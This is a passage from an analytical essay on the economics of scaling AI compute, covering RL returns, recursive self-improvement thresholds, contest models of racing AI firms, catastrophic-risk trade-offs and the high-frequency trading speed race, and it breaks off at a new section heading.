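For reinforcement learning and inference compute, researchers have no equivalent of loss that works across all tasks. They usually plot a benchmark score against the logarithm of compute, as OpenAI did for o1. A score cannot exceed 100%, so such a curve must flatten eventually. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments and fitted an S-shaped formula to the share of unseen problems that a model solved:

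P(C) = P₀ + (P_max − P₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

P₀ is the share solved before RL, P_max is the ceiling, M is the compute needed to get half the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, a run with compute M gets 50% of the gain, a run ten times larger gets 91%, and a run a hundred times larger gets 99%. The second tenfold increase adds only a fifth as much as the first. Some design choices raised the ceiling, while others mostly affected how quickly training approached it.

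Each ceiling applies to one starting model, one recipe and one set of problems. A developer near the ceiling can raise it by starting from a better pretrained model or adding harder problems, but that takes time as well as compute. In explaining why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI notes that scaling up this stage requires a lot of testing and high-quality data. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it scaled this stage up as far as it could on a smaller model instead.

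*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives a more basic reason to expect poor returns from RL. In pretraining, every token comes with its own correct answer. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, that answer conveys at most about 16 bits of information, and it still conveys around 3 bits once the model predicts text well. In RL, a model may write thousands of tokens before a program marks the whole attempt right or wrong. That mark conveys an average of one bit if the model succeeds half the time, and less otherwise. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits, because the result is so predictable.

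DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, or less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. Ord guesses that a model might need a million tokens to attempt a task that would take a person an hour or two. At that length, a unit of RL compute would offer on the order of a millionth as much information as a unit of pretraining compute. The ratio gets worse as developers train models on longer tasks, since doubling the length of an attempt halves the information per token.

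Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn much less than the limit in pretraining. He adds that developers can give partial credit, and that learning whether a plan worked may be worth far more than learning the exact wording of a stranger's comment on the internet. The results for o1 and o3 suggest that this last point matters a lot. Raschka's description of the stages may explain why. Pretraining supplies the knowledge, and later training teaches the model to access it, which may take far fewer bits.

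Ord guesses that RL makes models much better at the tasks they practise but, unlike pretraining, improves little else. Later evidence partly supports him. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of progress. Progress on three of them sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. All three relied heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, based on machine-learning puzzles that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

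The returns have not run out so far. OpenAI's best score in the table rose another 27 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. But pretraining improved over the same period, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gain came from RL.

Inference compute has diminishing returns too. METR (2026) compares how much AI agents and people achieve for a given amount of money. Agents do better on small budgets and people on large ones, because the returns to spending on agents diminish faster. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which an agent and people perform equally well. A better model can raise that budget, and if people never caught up, money would always be better spent on agents.

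Some of the apparent progress in AI might come from letting models run longer at rising cost. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A reader's comment on it suggests checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it does, each additional hour of work is becoming more expensive.

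### How much compute Anthropic's models needed

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less. Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

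Kaplan's explanation is that methods have improved so fast that they now account for most of the growth in capability. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 achieves what would have taken 9 × 10^26 with the methods of 2024. If it grows tenfold, the equivalent is 10^28. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. (Falling costs of this kind also help companies that are behind.)

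Anthropic still needs a lot of compute. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need large amounts for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. So the size of the largest run is becoming a poor measure of the race. A company that buys ten times as many chips may use most of them to find better methods, and the return then depends on how many discoveries the extra experiments produce.

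### When better AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems can do some of that research themselves, each improvement helps to produce the next. This is called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term differently. METR (2026) found that some apply it to any feedback from better models to further improvement, while others require growth faster than exponential, or research that needs no people. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask the narrower question of whether progress would keep accelerating if human researchers and compute stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

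The answer depends on two opposing forces. More research effort, R, produces more discoveries, but each discovery also makes the next one harder to find. In a standard economic model, the growth rate of efficiency F is proportional to

R^λ/F^β

where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research. When F grows at a steady rate, each doubling of research effort brings r doublings of efficiency.

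If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling efficiency doubles the effective number of systems, R grows in proportion to F and the growth rate is proportional to F^(λ−β). If β is 1, quadrupling efficiency halves the growth rate when λ is 0.5 (r = 0.5) and doubles it when λ is 1.5 (r = 1.5). The growth rate rises only if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency.

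People still do much of the research, and a better model raises research effort by an uncertain amount. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in the condition. They put r at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

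Cunningham and colleagues take the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required research effort to multiply by about 11, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that Anthropic's researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive, since they merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. A doubling would imply only about 4% per point.

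But the threshold is uncertain because it depends on the estimate that efficiency triples every year. With the highest cited estimate, a tenfold yearly gain, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% figure. If research inputs have also grown faster than threefold, r comes back down. The published data are not enough to show which of these is closer to the truth.

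A second estimate of the effect is less alarming. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain in research effort per point equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that older studies put at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach 15%, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget this way. No company publishes this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. That share cannot have been above 1% at the start, but even much slower growth would make it large within a few more years.

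Other evidence also suggests that AI is becoming useful in research. When Anthropic compared decisions about what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Outsiders had been more cautious. In a 2025 survey, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and skilled forecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029.

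The recent acceleration in capabilities is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development than it may seem. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), examined OpenAI and Anthropic separately. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. This second speed-up looks much like the first, a single doubling of the rate followed by steady growth, though many people credit it to AI assistance. Self-sustaining acceleration would make the scores rise faster and faster. Perhaps Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI.

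Even if AI could do all the thinking, research might run short of chips for experiments, and it is unclear how far clever researchers can make up for having fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024, but the two versions of their model gave conflicting results. If new methods only help in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, a fixed stock of chips would also limit what better software could achieve.

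A feedback loop can also be strong at first and then fade. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that step, the total compute needed falls by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this sort, especially on problems where a computer can quickly check whether a change helped. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms but not at messier work, in which case research would accelerate long before the rest of the economy. METR considers none of the evidence for such limits overwhelming and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

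The loop can also run through money. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening within individual AI companies. It lowers the return to research needed for acceleration, because compute no longer stays fixed. It also makes MacKenzie's second motive more specific, since a company that believes it is near the threshold has a reason to buy compute that current test scores would not justify. The best available estimate, though uncertain, still puts the industry below that threshold.

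## Where one firm, rival firms and society would each stop

A lone firm, a firm with rivals and society as a whole count different gains and costs, so they would stop buying compute at different points. A small model shows how far apart those points can be. Its figures are invented and can be read as billions of dollars.

### A firm with no rival

Suppose a firm spends x on compute and earns v·ln(x) from the resulting AI model. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and v measures how much money the firm can make from capability. This is Altman's logarithm with a price attached, so every doubling of spending adds the same amount to earnings, about 0.69v. The firm's profit is

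v·ln(x) − x

The next dollar of compute brings in v/x dollars, and this return falls as x grows. The firm should keep buying until the return drops to one dollar, at x = v.

If v is 50, the firm spends 50. If it spent 75, it would have a better AI model but about 4.7 less profit, because the extra 25 of spending would add only 20.3 to its earnings. So a lone firm with logarithmic returns stops at a level of spending proportional to how much capability is worth to it.

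### Adding a rival

Now let two such firms also compete for a prize worth V, for example the position of market leader. Economists call this a contest, a situation in which rivals spend money they cannot recover to raise their chance of a prize. Each firm's capability is the logarithm of its spending, and its chance of winning depends on the gap between its capability and its rival's:

p₁ = 1/(1 + e^(−r(ln x₁ − ln x₂)))

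With no gap, each firm has an even chance. The number r is the contest's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a spending advantage raises the chance of winning. (It has nothing to do with the return to research, for which economists use the same letter.) Because e^(r·ln x) equals x^r, the formula simplifies to

p₁ = x₁^r/(x₁^r + x₂^r)

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this formula in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win privileges such as a monopoly licence. If r is 1, a firm that spends twice as much as its rival has about a 67% chance of winning. That chance is 80% if r is 2 and about 59% if r is 0.5.

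*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares Tullock's formula, in which success depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources, with one in which it depends on the difference. With logarithmic returns, the second formula becomes the first, because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio.

In the difference form, both sides may settle on spending nothing. Hirshleifer gives an example with a prize of 100 in which the first unit of effort would gain only as much as it costs, so neither side has a reason to start. This can never happen in the ratio form, because if neither side is spending, even the smallest outlay raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Logarithmic returns therefore always give rivals a reason to start spending, and limit only how far the contest goes after that.

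To find the limit, consider a firm that is level with its rival. If it spends 1% more, its chance of winning rises by r/4 of a percentage point. The next dollar therefore brings in (v + rV/4)/x dollars from ordinary earnings and the contest together, and both firms stop at

x = v + rV/4

With v = 50, V = 100 and r = 1, each firm spends 75 instead of 50. The table shows one firm's profit, including its expected share of the prize, when each firm can spend either 50 or 75.

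| | Rival spends 50 | Rival spends 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm spends 50 | 195.6 | 185.6 |
| Firm spends 75 | 200.9 | 190.9 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm gains about 5.3 by spending 75 instead of 50. If both firms spend 75, each still has an even chance of winning the prize, but each is about 4.7 worse off than if both had stopped at 50. The loss is much smaller than the extra 25 spent because each firm recovers most of that money through ordinary earnings from a better AI model.

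The loss grows faster than the prize, though. If V were 400, four times as large, each firm would spend 150 and end up about 45 worse off, which is more than nine times the loss. Whether rivalry in AI causes a minor loss or a serious one therefore depends on the real sizes of r and V.

### Losses, more rivals and very decisive contests

V is the difference between winning and losing, so the harm of losing counts as much as the gain from winning. If the winner gains 40 and the loser's existing business shrinks by 60, V is still 100 and each firm still spends 75. The same is true if the winner gains nothing and the loser's business shrinks by 100. Firms spend the same whether they race for gain or from fear of loss, but their profits differ greatly, since firms that race only to avoid loss would all have been better off without the contest.

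With n equal firms, each spends

x = v + rV(n − 1)/n²

The next table keeps v = 50, V = 100 and r = 1.

| Firms | Each firm's spending | Part due to the contest | Contest spending by all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 66 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 59 | 9 | 90 |

As the number of rivals grows, each firm has less chance of winning and spends less on the contest, but the firms' combined contest spending takes up a growing share of the prize. When r is 1, this total approaches the full prize of 100. The table also assumes that every firm has its own customers. If new firms only divide up the existing customers, v shrinks for each firm and total spending rises more slowly.

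The formula fails when r is high. In a pure contest between two firms, with v = 0 and r = 3, it has each firm spending 75 for an even chance at 100, which loses 25 on average. Each would rather stay out. But if one stays out, the other can win with almost no spending, and then the first wants to come back in, so no pair of fixed amounts is stable. *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) showed that above r = 2 this game still has an equilibrium, in which the firms randomise their spending.

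Ordinary earnings let the simple answer hold at higher values of r, because part of what each firm spends pays off even if it loses the prize. With v = 50 and V = 100, it holds until r is a little above 4. At r = 5, the formula has each firm spending 175 for a profit of 133, but a firm that gave up on the prize and spent 50 would make 146. In a very decisive contest, we should expect surges and sudden withdrawals that are hard to predict from costs and revenues, even though companies don't literally choose their spending at random.

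### A prize at an unknown threshold

MacKenzie's second motive is the hope of a sudden qualitative change. Suppose each tenfold increase in spending has a 10% chance of reaching a system worth $10 trillion. That chance is worth $1 trillion on average, so a risk-neutral actor, who cares only about the average outcome, would spend up to $1 trillion on each step. The actor would go from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which costs $900 billion, but would not continue to $10 trillion, which costs another $9 trillion for the same chance.

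A firm can stop partway through a step. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere along the logarithmic scale, the expected prize grows by $1 trillion per tenfold increase, or $434 billion × ln(x), which is the lone firm's formula with v = $434 billion. A firm that commits its budget in advance and has no other source of earnings should therefore stop at $434 billion. The hope of a breakthrough is equivalent to a larger v, and it justifies unlimited spending only if the prize or the odds are unlimited too.

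Repeated failure need not discourage such a firm. Suppose it believes there is a 50% chance that the threshold lies within the next five steps, with 10% for each. After four failures, that chance has fallen to 17%, but all of it now rests on the fifth step. The fifth step is therefore more likely to reach the threshold than the first was, at 10%. The only reason not to take it is its cost, which is ten thousand times that of the first step.

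Whether the owner is risk neutral matters a great deal, because the gamble fails nine times out of ten. An owner with $2 trillion whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth would pay at most about $355 billion for the same 10% chance. Shareholders with small stakes in many companies can be nearly risk neutral. A founder with most of their fortune in one company probably shouldn't be, though some founders seem to enjoy the risk.

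A rival can make this gamble less attractive. If two firms each spend $900 billion to reach the same threshold, each has a 5% chance of the prize, and that chance is worth $500 billion. Matching a rival's spending would be worthwhile only if losing to that rival cost the firm more than $8 trillion on top of the prize itself. A loss that large is more plausible for a country than for a company.

### What society would count

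If the prize V is only existing business that changes hands, it makes no difference to society which firm wins it. The net benefit to society therefore excludes that part of the firms' reward, but it includes other gains and losses that the firms ignore.

Users usually get more from a product than they pay for it, and other developers learn from methods that become public. Suppose these benefits are worth 40·ln(x) on top of the firm's own 50·ln(x). Society would then want a lone firm to spend 90, more than the 75 that rivalry produces. The race would push spending in the right direction, and an agreement to hold it at 50 would hurt users more than it helped the firms. The benefit is less clear with two firms, because a second AI model about as good as the first may add little for users.

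Next, suppose every dollar of compute does 20 cents of damage through pollution and other burdens on neighbours. Society should stop where 90/x equals 1.20, at x = 75. Finally, suppose greater capability also brings a risk of catastrophe with an expected cost of 60·ln(x). That leaves a net benefit of 30·ln(x), so society should stop at x = 25.

| Whose decision, and what it includes | Spending per firm |
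|---|---|
| A lone firm's earnings | 50 |
| Two rivals' earnings and the contest | 75 |
| Society: earnings and benefits to users | 90 |
| Society: the same, less pollution | 75 |
| Society: the same, less pollution and catastrophic risk | 25 |

With these figures, catastrophic risk moves the social stopping point from the rivals' level to half of what a lone firm would choose, so ending the rivalry would not be enough to reach it. People who agree about everything else in the model can still disagree about whether AI companies spend too much, depending on whether they think that risk is negligible or large.

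Competition does not always make pollution worse. *Power Couple?* (2026) models AI developers' use of renewable energy. In the model, a dominant developer with concentrated profits has a stronger incentive to expand compute on carbon-intensive power. Competition lowers the return to scale and makes developers more sensitive to energy costs. Under some market conditions, at least one of two competing developers runs entirely on renewable power.

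### When the danger falls on everyone

When AI carries catastrophic risk, a firm that speeds up endangers its rivals as well as itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs as AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

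Going slower allows more time for safety research. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the hazard by enough, and Gan calculates how large that cut must be. (A cut of 1% here means 0.01 off the cumulative hazard, which is close to one percentage point of risk when the risk is small.)

| | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
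|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The lowest figure, 0.25%, is the cost of waiting a month at an interest rate of 3% a year. A lab that decides for itself counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so its figure is three times as high, 0.75%. Competition with rival labs adds another 7.5 percentage points. The two effects also multiply, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger in effect triples the weight of every private reason to hurry.

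These results depend on the model's assumptions. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose 50%. The model therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that labs are in one. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for an average of 44% of the gap rather than 65%. The common rule also serves only the labs' joint interest, leaving out users, who may want faster progress, and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe.

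More rivals make each lab in this model race harder, unlike in the Tullock contest. With two labs, each spends 11% of its compute on capability research. With three, each spends 50%, and with four, each hits the model's ceiling of 95%. A firm in the Tullock contest pays all of its own costs, but here much of the harm from speed falls on others, and each lab's share of that harm shrinks as labs join. This result assumes that adding labs doesn't change the total hazard at a given speed. If every added lab brings its own full hazard, each lab may slow down, though the total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

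A firm may even keep racing to build a system that it expects to leave it worse off. Suppose a new system has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 200, and otherwise earns its developer 100. Developing it alone is worth 60 − 80 = −20, so a lone firm would refuse. But if a rival will build it regardless, staying out is worth −80, while joining with an even chance of winning the race is worth 30 − 80 = −50. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms race in this way once their number passes a critical level. As Dziuda put it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

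Giving firms fewer resources may not reduce the risk. In the same model, extra resources always speed up development, but firms also spend some of them on safety. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, and success is still worth having, more resources can make the outcome safer.

On the other hand, danger to the firms themselves can stop a race. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* shows that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper limit is where each of two equally advanced firms would stop even if it could pull ahead by continuing alone.

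One of the paper's examples has much the same structure as x = v + rV/4. Each unit of progress raises a firm's profit by 30% through better technology, and by another 50% through market share if the two firms are level. Each firm stops once the risk of disaster offsets its gain. With a hazard rate that starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of progress, firms that aren't competing stop after 1.0 units, while rivals stop between 1.9 and 3.5.

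In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms race if that danger is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself. Holding back is harder when firms can temporarily hide their progress, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The firms consider only their own profits, so they may accept a danger that society would not.

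### How much risk is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how long a society should run a technology that brings both rapid growth and a risk of extinction. It leaves out rivalry and supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI, takes all the risk from those years at once, and, if it survives, enjoys the higher consumption permanently.

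One more year is worth it as long as

value of a year of life ≤ g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. Americans' choices about risk put a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. With g = 10% and δ = 1% the right-hand side is 10, so society should start. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and staying alive means more. They should stop when a year of life has become worth ten years' consumption.

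How soon that happens depends on how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls off, which economists describe with a number, γ. At γ = 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit. At γ = 2 or 3, it approaches an upper limit, however much consumption grows.

| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption afterwards | Risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
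| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio g/δ is 5, which is below six, so society should not start at all, whatever γ is. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", and experts disagree about the risk by much more than the one percentage point that changes the answer from 40 years to none.

The preferred stopping point also depends on how much a person consumes. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run AI for about 11 years instead of 4.5, and for about five years even at the 2% risk. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so where society should stop depends partly on whose preferences count.

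A second version treats the extinction risk as a single gamble taken when AI arrives, followed by permanently faster growth. At γ = 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only up to 7.1% for instant, infinite consumption. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk in the 10% case would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Diminishing returns to consumption don't reduce the benefit of longer life, because that benefit and the loss from extinction are both measured in years of life.

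Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI does not lengthen lives, the extra weight lowers it, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If AI does lengthen lives, then in the case of infinite consumption the extra weight raises the acceptable risk above 90%. I would not put much trust in that last result, which relies on adding up well-being across a population that grows faster forever because fewer people die.

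In a simpler case with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

The model also assumes that AI delivers 10% growth for as long as it runs. Each increase in consumption adds less enjoyment than the last, but the technology itself has no diminishing returns. If further progress instead brought 5% annual growth for the same 1% risk, g/δ would fall to 5 and society should stop at once.

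Jones concedes that the calculation leaves out safety research, which might make it best to wait until the risk has fallen as far as it can. The calculation also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would stop earlier.

Houlden addresses the first of these omissions in a reply, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, and also assumes the economy would grow 2% a year without AI. This growth makes the gamble on AI less attractive, since stopping no longer means stagnation. The effect is modest in most cases, but in one it cuts the best period for running AI from 37 years to 15, and in another it makes AI not worth starting.

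Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, in a scenario where AI would bring 30% growth. The pause helps only if the benefit of extra consumption falls off slowly and either society gives the future a lot of weight or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases, it lowers that value by around 0.4% because the delay outweighs the added safety. In August 2025, Houlden disclosed a coding error that affected the reply's results on the best length for a pause. The corrected results include worthwhile pauses that were missing from the original ones.

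In both calculations, a single planner decides for everyone. The pseudonymous forum user harsimony, who has also proposed changes to Jones's model, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, a 1% chance of extinction costs each American $100,000, or about $34 trillion for the whole country. A company worth $2 trillion that decided alone and counted only its own value would put the cost of the same risk at $20 billion.

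## The speed race in high-frequency trading

The contest models above mostly use invented figures, but in high-frequency trading, economists have measured both the prize and the margin by which firms win it. This automated trading makes up about half of all buying and selling in many of the world's most important markets, according to MacKenzie's *Just how fast?* (2019).

### How a stale offer starts a race

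News about the overall value of American shares usually affects prices first near Chicago, where the Chicago Mercantile Exchange trades the E-Mini, a contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders can take a large position in the E-Mini with a small deposit, so those who think they have new information tend to trade it first. The shares themselves trade in data centres in northern New Jersey, where prices follow a fraction of a second later.

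As a hypothetical example, suppose a firm in New Jersey is offering 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the index, at $500.02 each. The firm is a market maker, so it continually offers both to buy and to sell, and profits from the gap between its two prices. The E-Mini then jumps, and each share of the fund is now worth $500.11. Until the market maker withdraws its offer, anyone who accepts it gains 9 cents a share, or $90 in total. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay between a market event and a trader's response.

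The exchange's computer handles messages about a given stock one at a time, in order of arrival. The first order to reach it buys all 1,000 shares, and the second gets nothing, even if it arrives only a millionth of a second later. The market maker is racing too, because it avoids the loss only if its cancellation arrives before the first order.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the speed race to this one-at-a-time rule. In older theories of markets, traders profit by knowing something that others don't. Here, even if every firm sees the same public price at the same moment and owns identical equipment, one of them still gets the $90, because the computer has to process someone's order first.

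In an example with ten equally fast firms, one makes the market and the other nine try to snipe its quotes. Each sniper wins a tenth of the time and earns an average of $9 per price jump. The market maker escapes a tenth of the time and loses $90 otherwise, an average loss of $81. It will keep making the market only if it does as well as the snipers, so it must widen the gap between its buying and selling prices enough to collect $90 from ordinary customers between jumps. Investors therefore pay the full $90, and the ten firms together can afford to spend up to that amount on speed for each jump.

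A slow market maker with the same prices would also collect $90, but it would lose $90 at every jump, so it would earn nothing. Speed is worth about $9 a jump to that firm even if it never intends to snipe. If all ten fast firms double their speed, each has the same odds as before and investors still pay $90.

### From fibre to microwaves

Speed on this scale became useful when exchanges could match orders that quickly. MacKenzie said on Odd Lots that in the late 1990s the established electronic system, Instinet, might take a couple of seconds to match a buyer with a seller, while a newcomer called Island took two thousandths of a second. Trading firms began to put their computers next to the exchanges' own, and then to look for faster routes between exchanges. One firm, Getco, joined existing fibre-optic cables into the quickest path from Chicago to New Jersey. In 2010 Spread Networks opened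 a new cable along a straighter route.

MacKenzie conducted 337 interviews for his book *Trading at the Speed of Light*. A Cato Institute review of the book gives the one-way travel times between the Chicago exchange's data centre and NASDAQ's in New Jersey.

| Route | Milliseconds (thousandths of a second) |
|---|---|
| Fibre before Spread Networks | 8 |
| Spread Networks cable, 2010 | 6.65 |
| Microwave, 2016 | 3.98 |
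| Light in a vacuum | 3.94 |

Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, while radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light. The new cable was therefore soon too slow for the most urgent signals. From 2010 onwards, firms built 17 rival microwave links on the same route, each a chain of dishes on towers. By 2019, only three firms were still competing.

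Microwaves can't carry much data. *Be grateful for drizzle* (MacKenzie, 2014) describes how a Chicago company, Anova Technologies, tried to get round this with millimetre waves, which carry more but fail in heavy rain. Anova added lasers, which have most trouble with fog, so that one system could work when the other failed. MacKenzie heard that London's smaller raindrops would interfere less with the millimetre waves but much more with the lasers.

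By 2016 the fastest link was within 40 microseconds (millionths of a second) of the physical limit, and firms still found even smaller gains worth paying for. In 2017 Bloomberg reported that an affiliate of Jump Trading, a leading high-frequency firm, had bought a field across the road from the Chicago exchange's data centre for $14 million. An antenna there shortened the last stretch of cable and saved about one microsecond, or 0.025% of the journey. Jump's two remaining rivals then built their own antennae nearby. According to MacKenzie, they had to, because that microsecond decided who won. The data centre's owner later put up a tower inside the grounds, at least 30 metres closer than any of the firms' antennae.

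Spread Networks had saved 1.35 milliseconds, over a thousand times as much as the field did. Firms were still paying for speed, though the gains had almost vanished, because being first remained valuable.

The computers also got faster. In 2011 the quickest systems took about five microseconds to respond to new data. By 2018 they took 84 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), about the time light takes to travel 25 metres. Firms achieved this by moving work from ordinary processors to specialised chips and writing software to suit the physical details of each machine. In 2014 MacKenzie heard that a locked cage of servers in one data centre could easily cost over $1 million a year. A direct feed of the Chicago exchange's data cost $10,000 a month, which his informants considered cheap, and NASDAQ charged up to $10,000 a month for each wireless link to another exchange. A firm had to pay at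 least some of these costs again at every exchange where it traded.

Some firms also gave up safety for speed. A former trader told MacKenzie that his firm had been losing to faster rivals and declared "a war on latency". To reduce delays, it removed an automatic check that stopped programs from building up dangerous positions. A colleague then confused a plus with a minus, and his program began doubling its position repeatedly. He took 52 seconds to notice and stop it, by which time the firm had lost $3 million. His manager calculated that another 20 seconds would have bankrupted the firm. This is one man's story, but it resembles the laboratory experiment in which falling behind pushed players towards unsafe moves.

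### A prize that speed did not shrink

Budish, Cramton and Shim used exchange data from 2005 to 2011, timed to the millisecond, to study a single trade between the E-Mini and the largest fund that tracks the same index. The two prices moved almost perfectly together over a minute or an hour, but they were hardly correlated over a few milliseconds because one changed before the other. A trader could profit whenever the resulting gap was wide enough.

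The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the typical profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per E-Mini contract. How often opportunities arose depended mainly on how volatile the market was.

Competition in this trade raised the speed a firm needed to capture the profit, but it didn't reduce the profit itself, as competition normally does. The profit depended on how far the E-Mini moved before anyone in New Jersey could react, and faster computers did not shrink the price moves that news caused. In the contest model, V stayed the same while the cost of keeping up with rivals rose.

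Budish and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year. But it was an unusually obvious opportunity, and its value was little help in estimating what all such races were worth.

### Counting the losers in London

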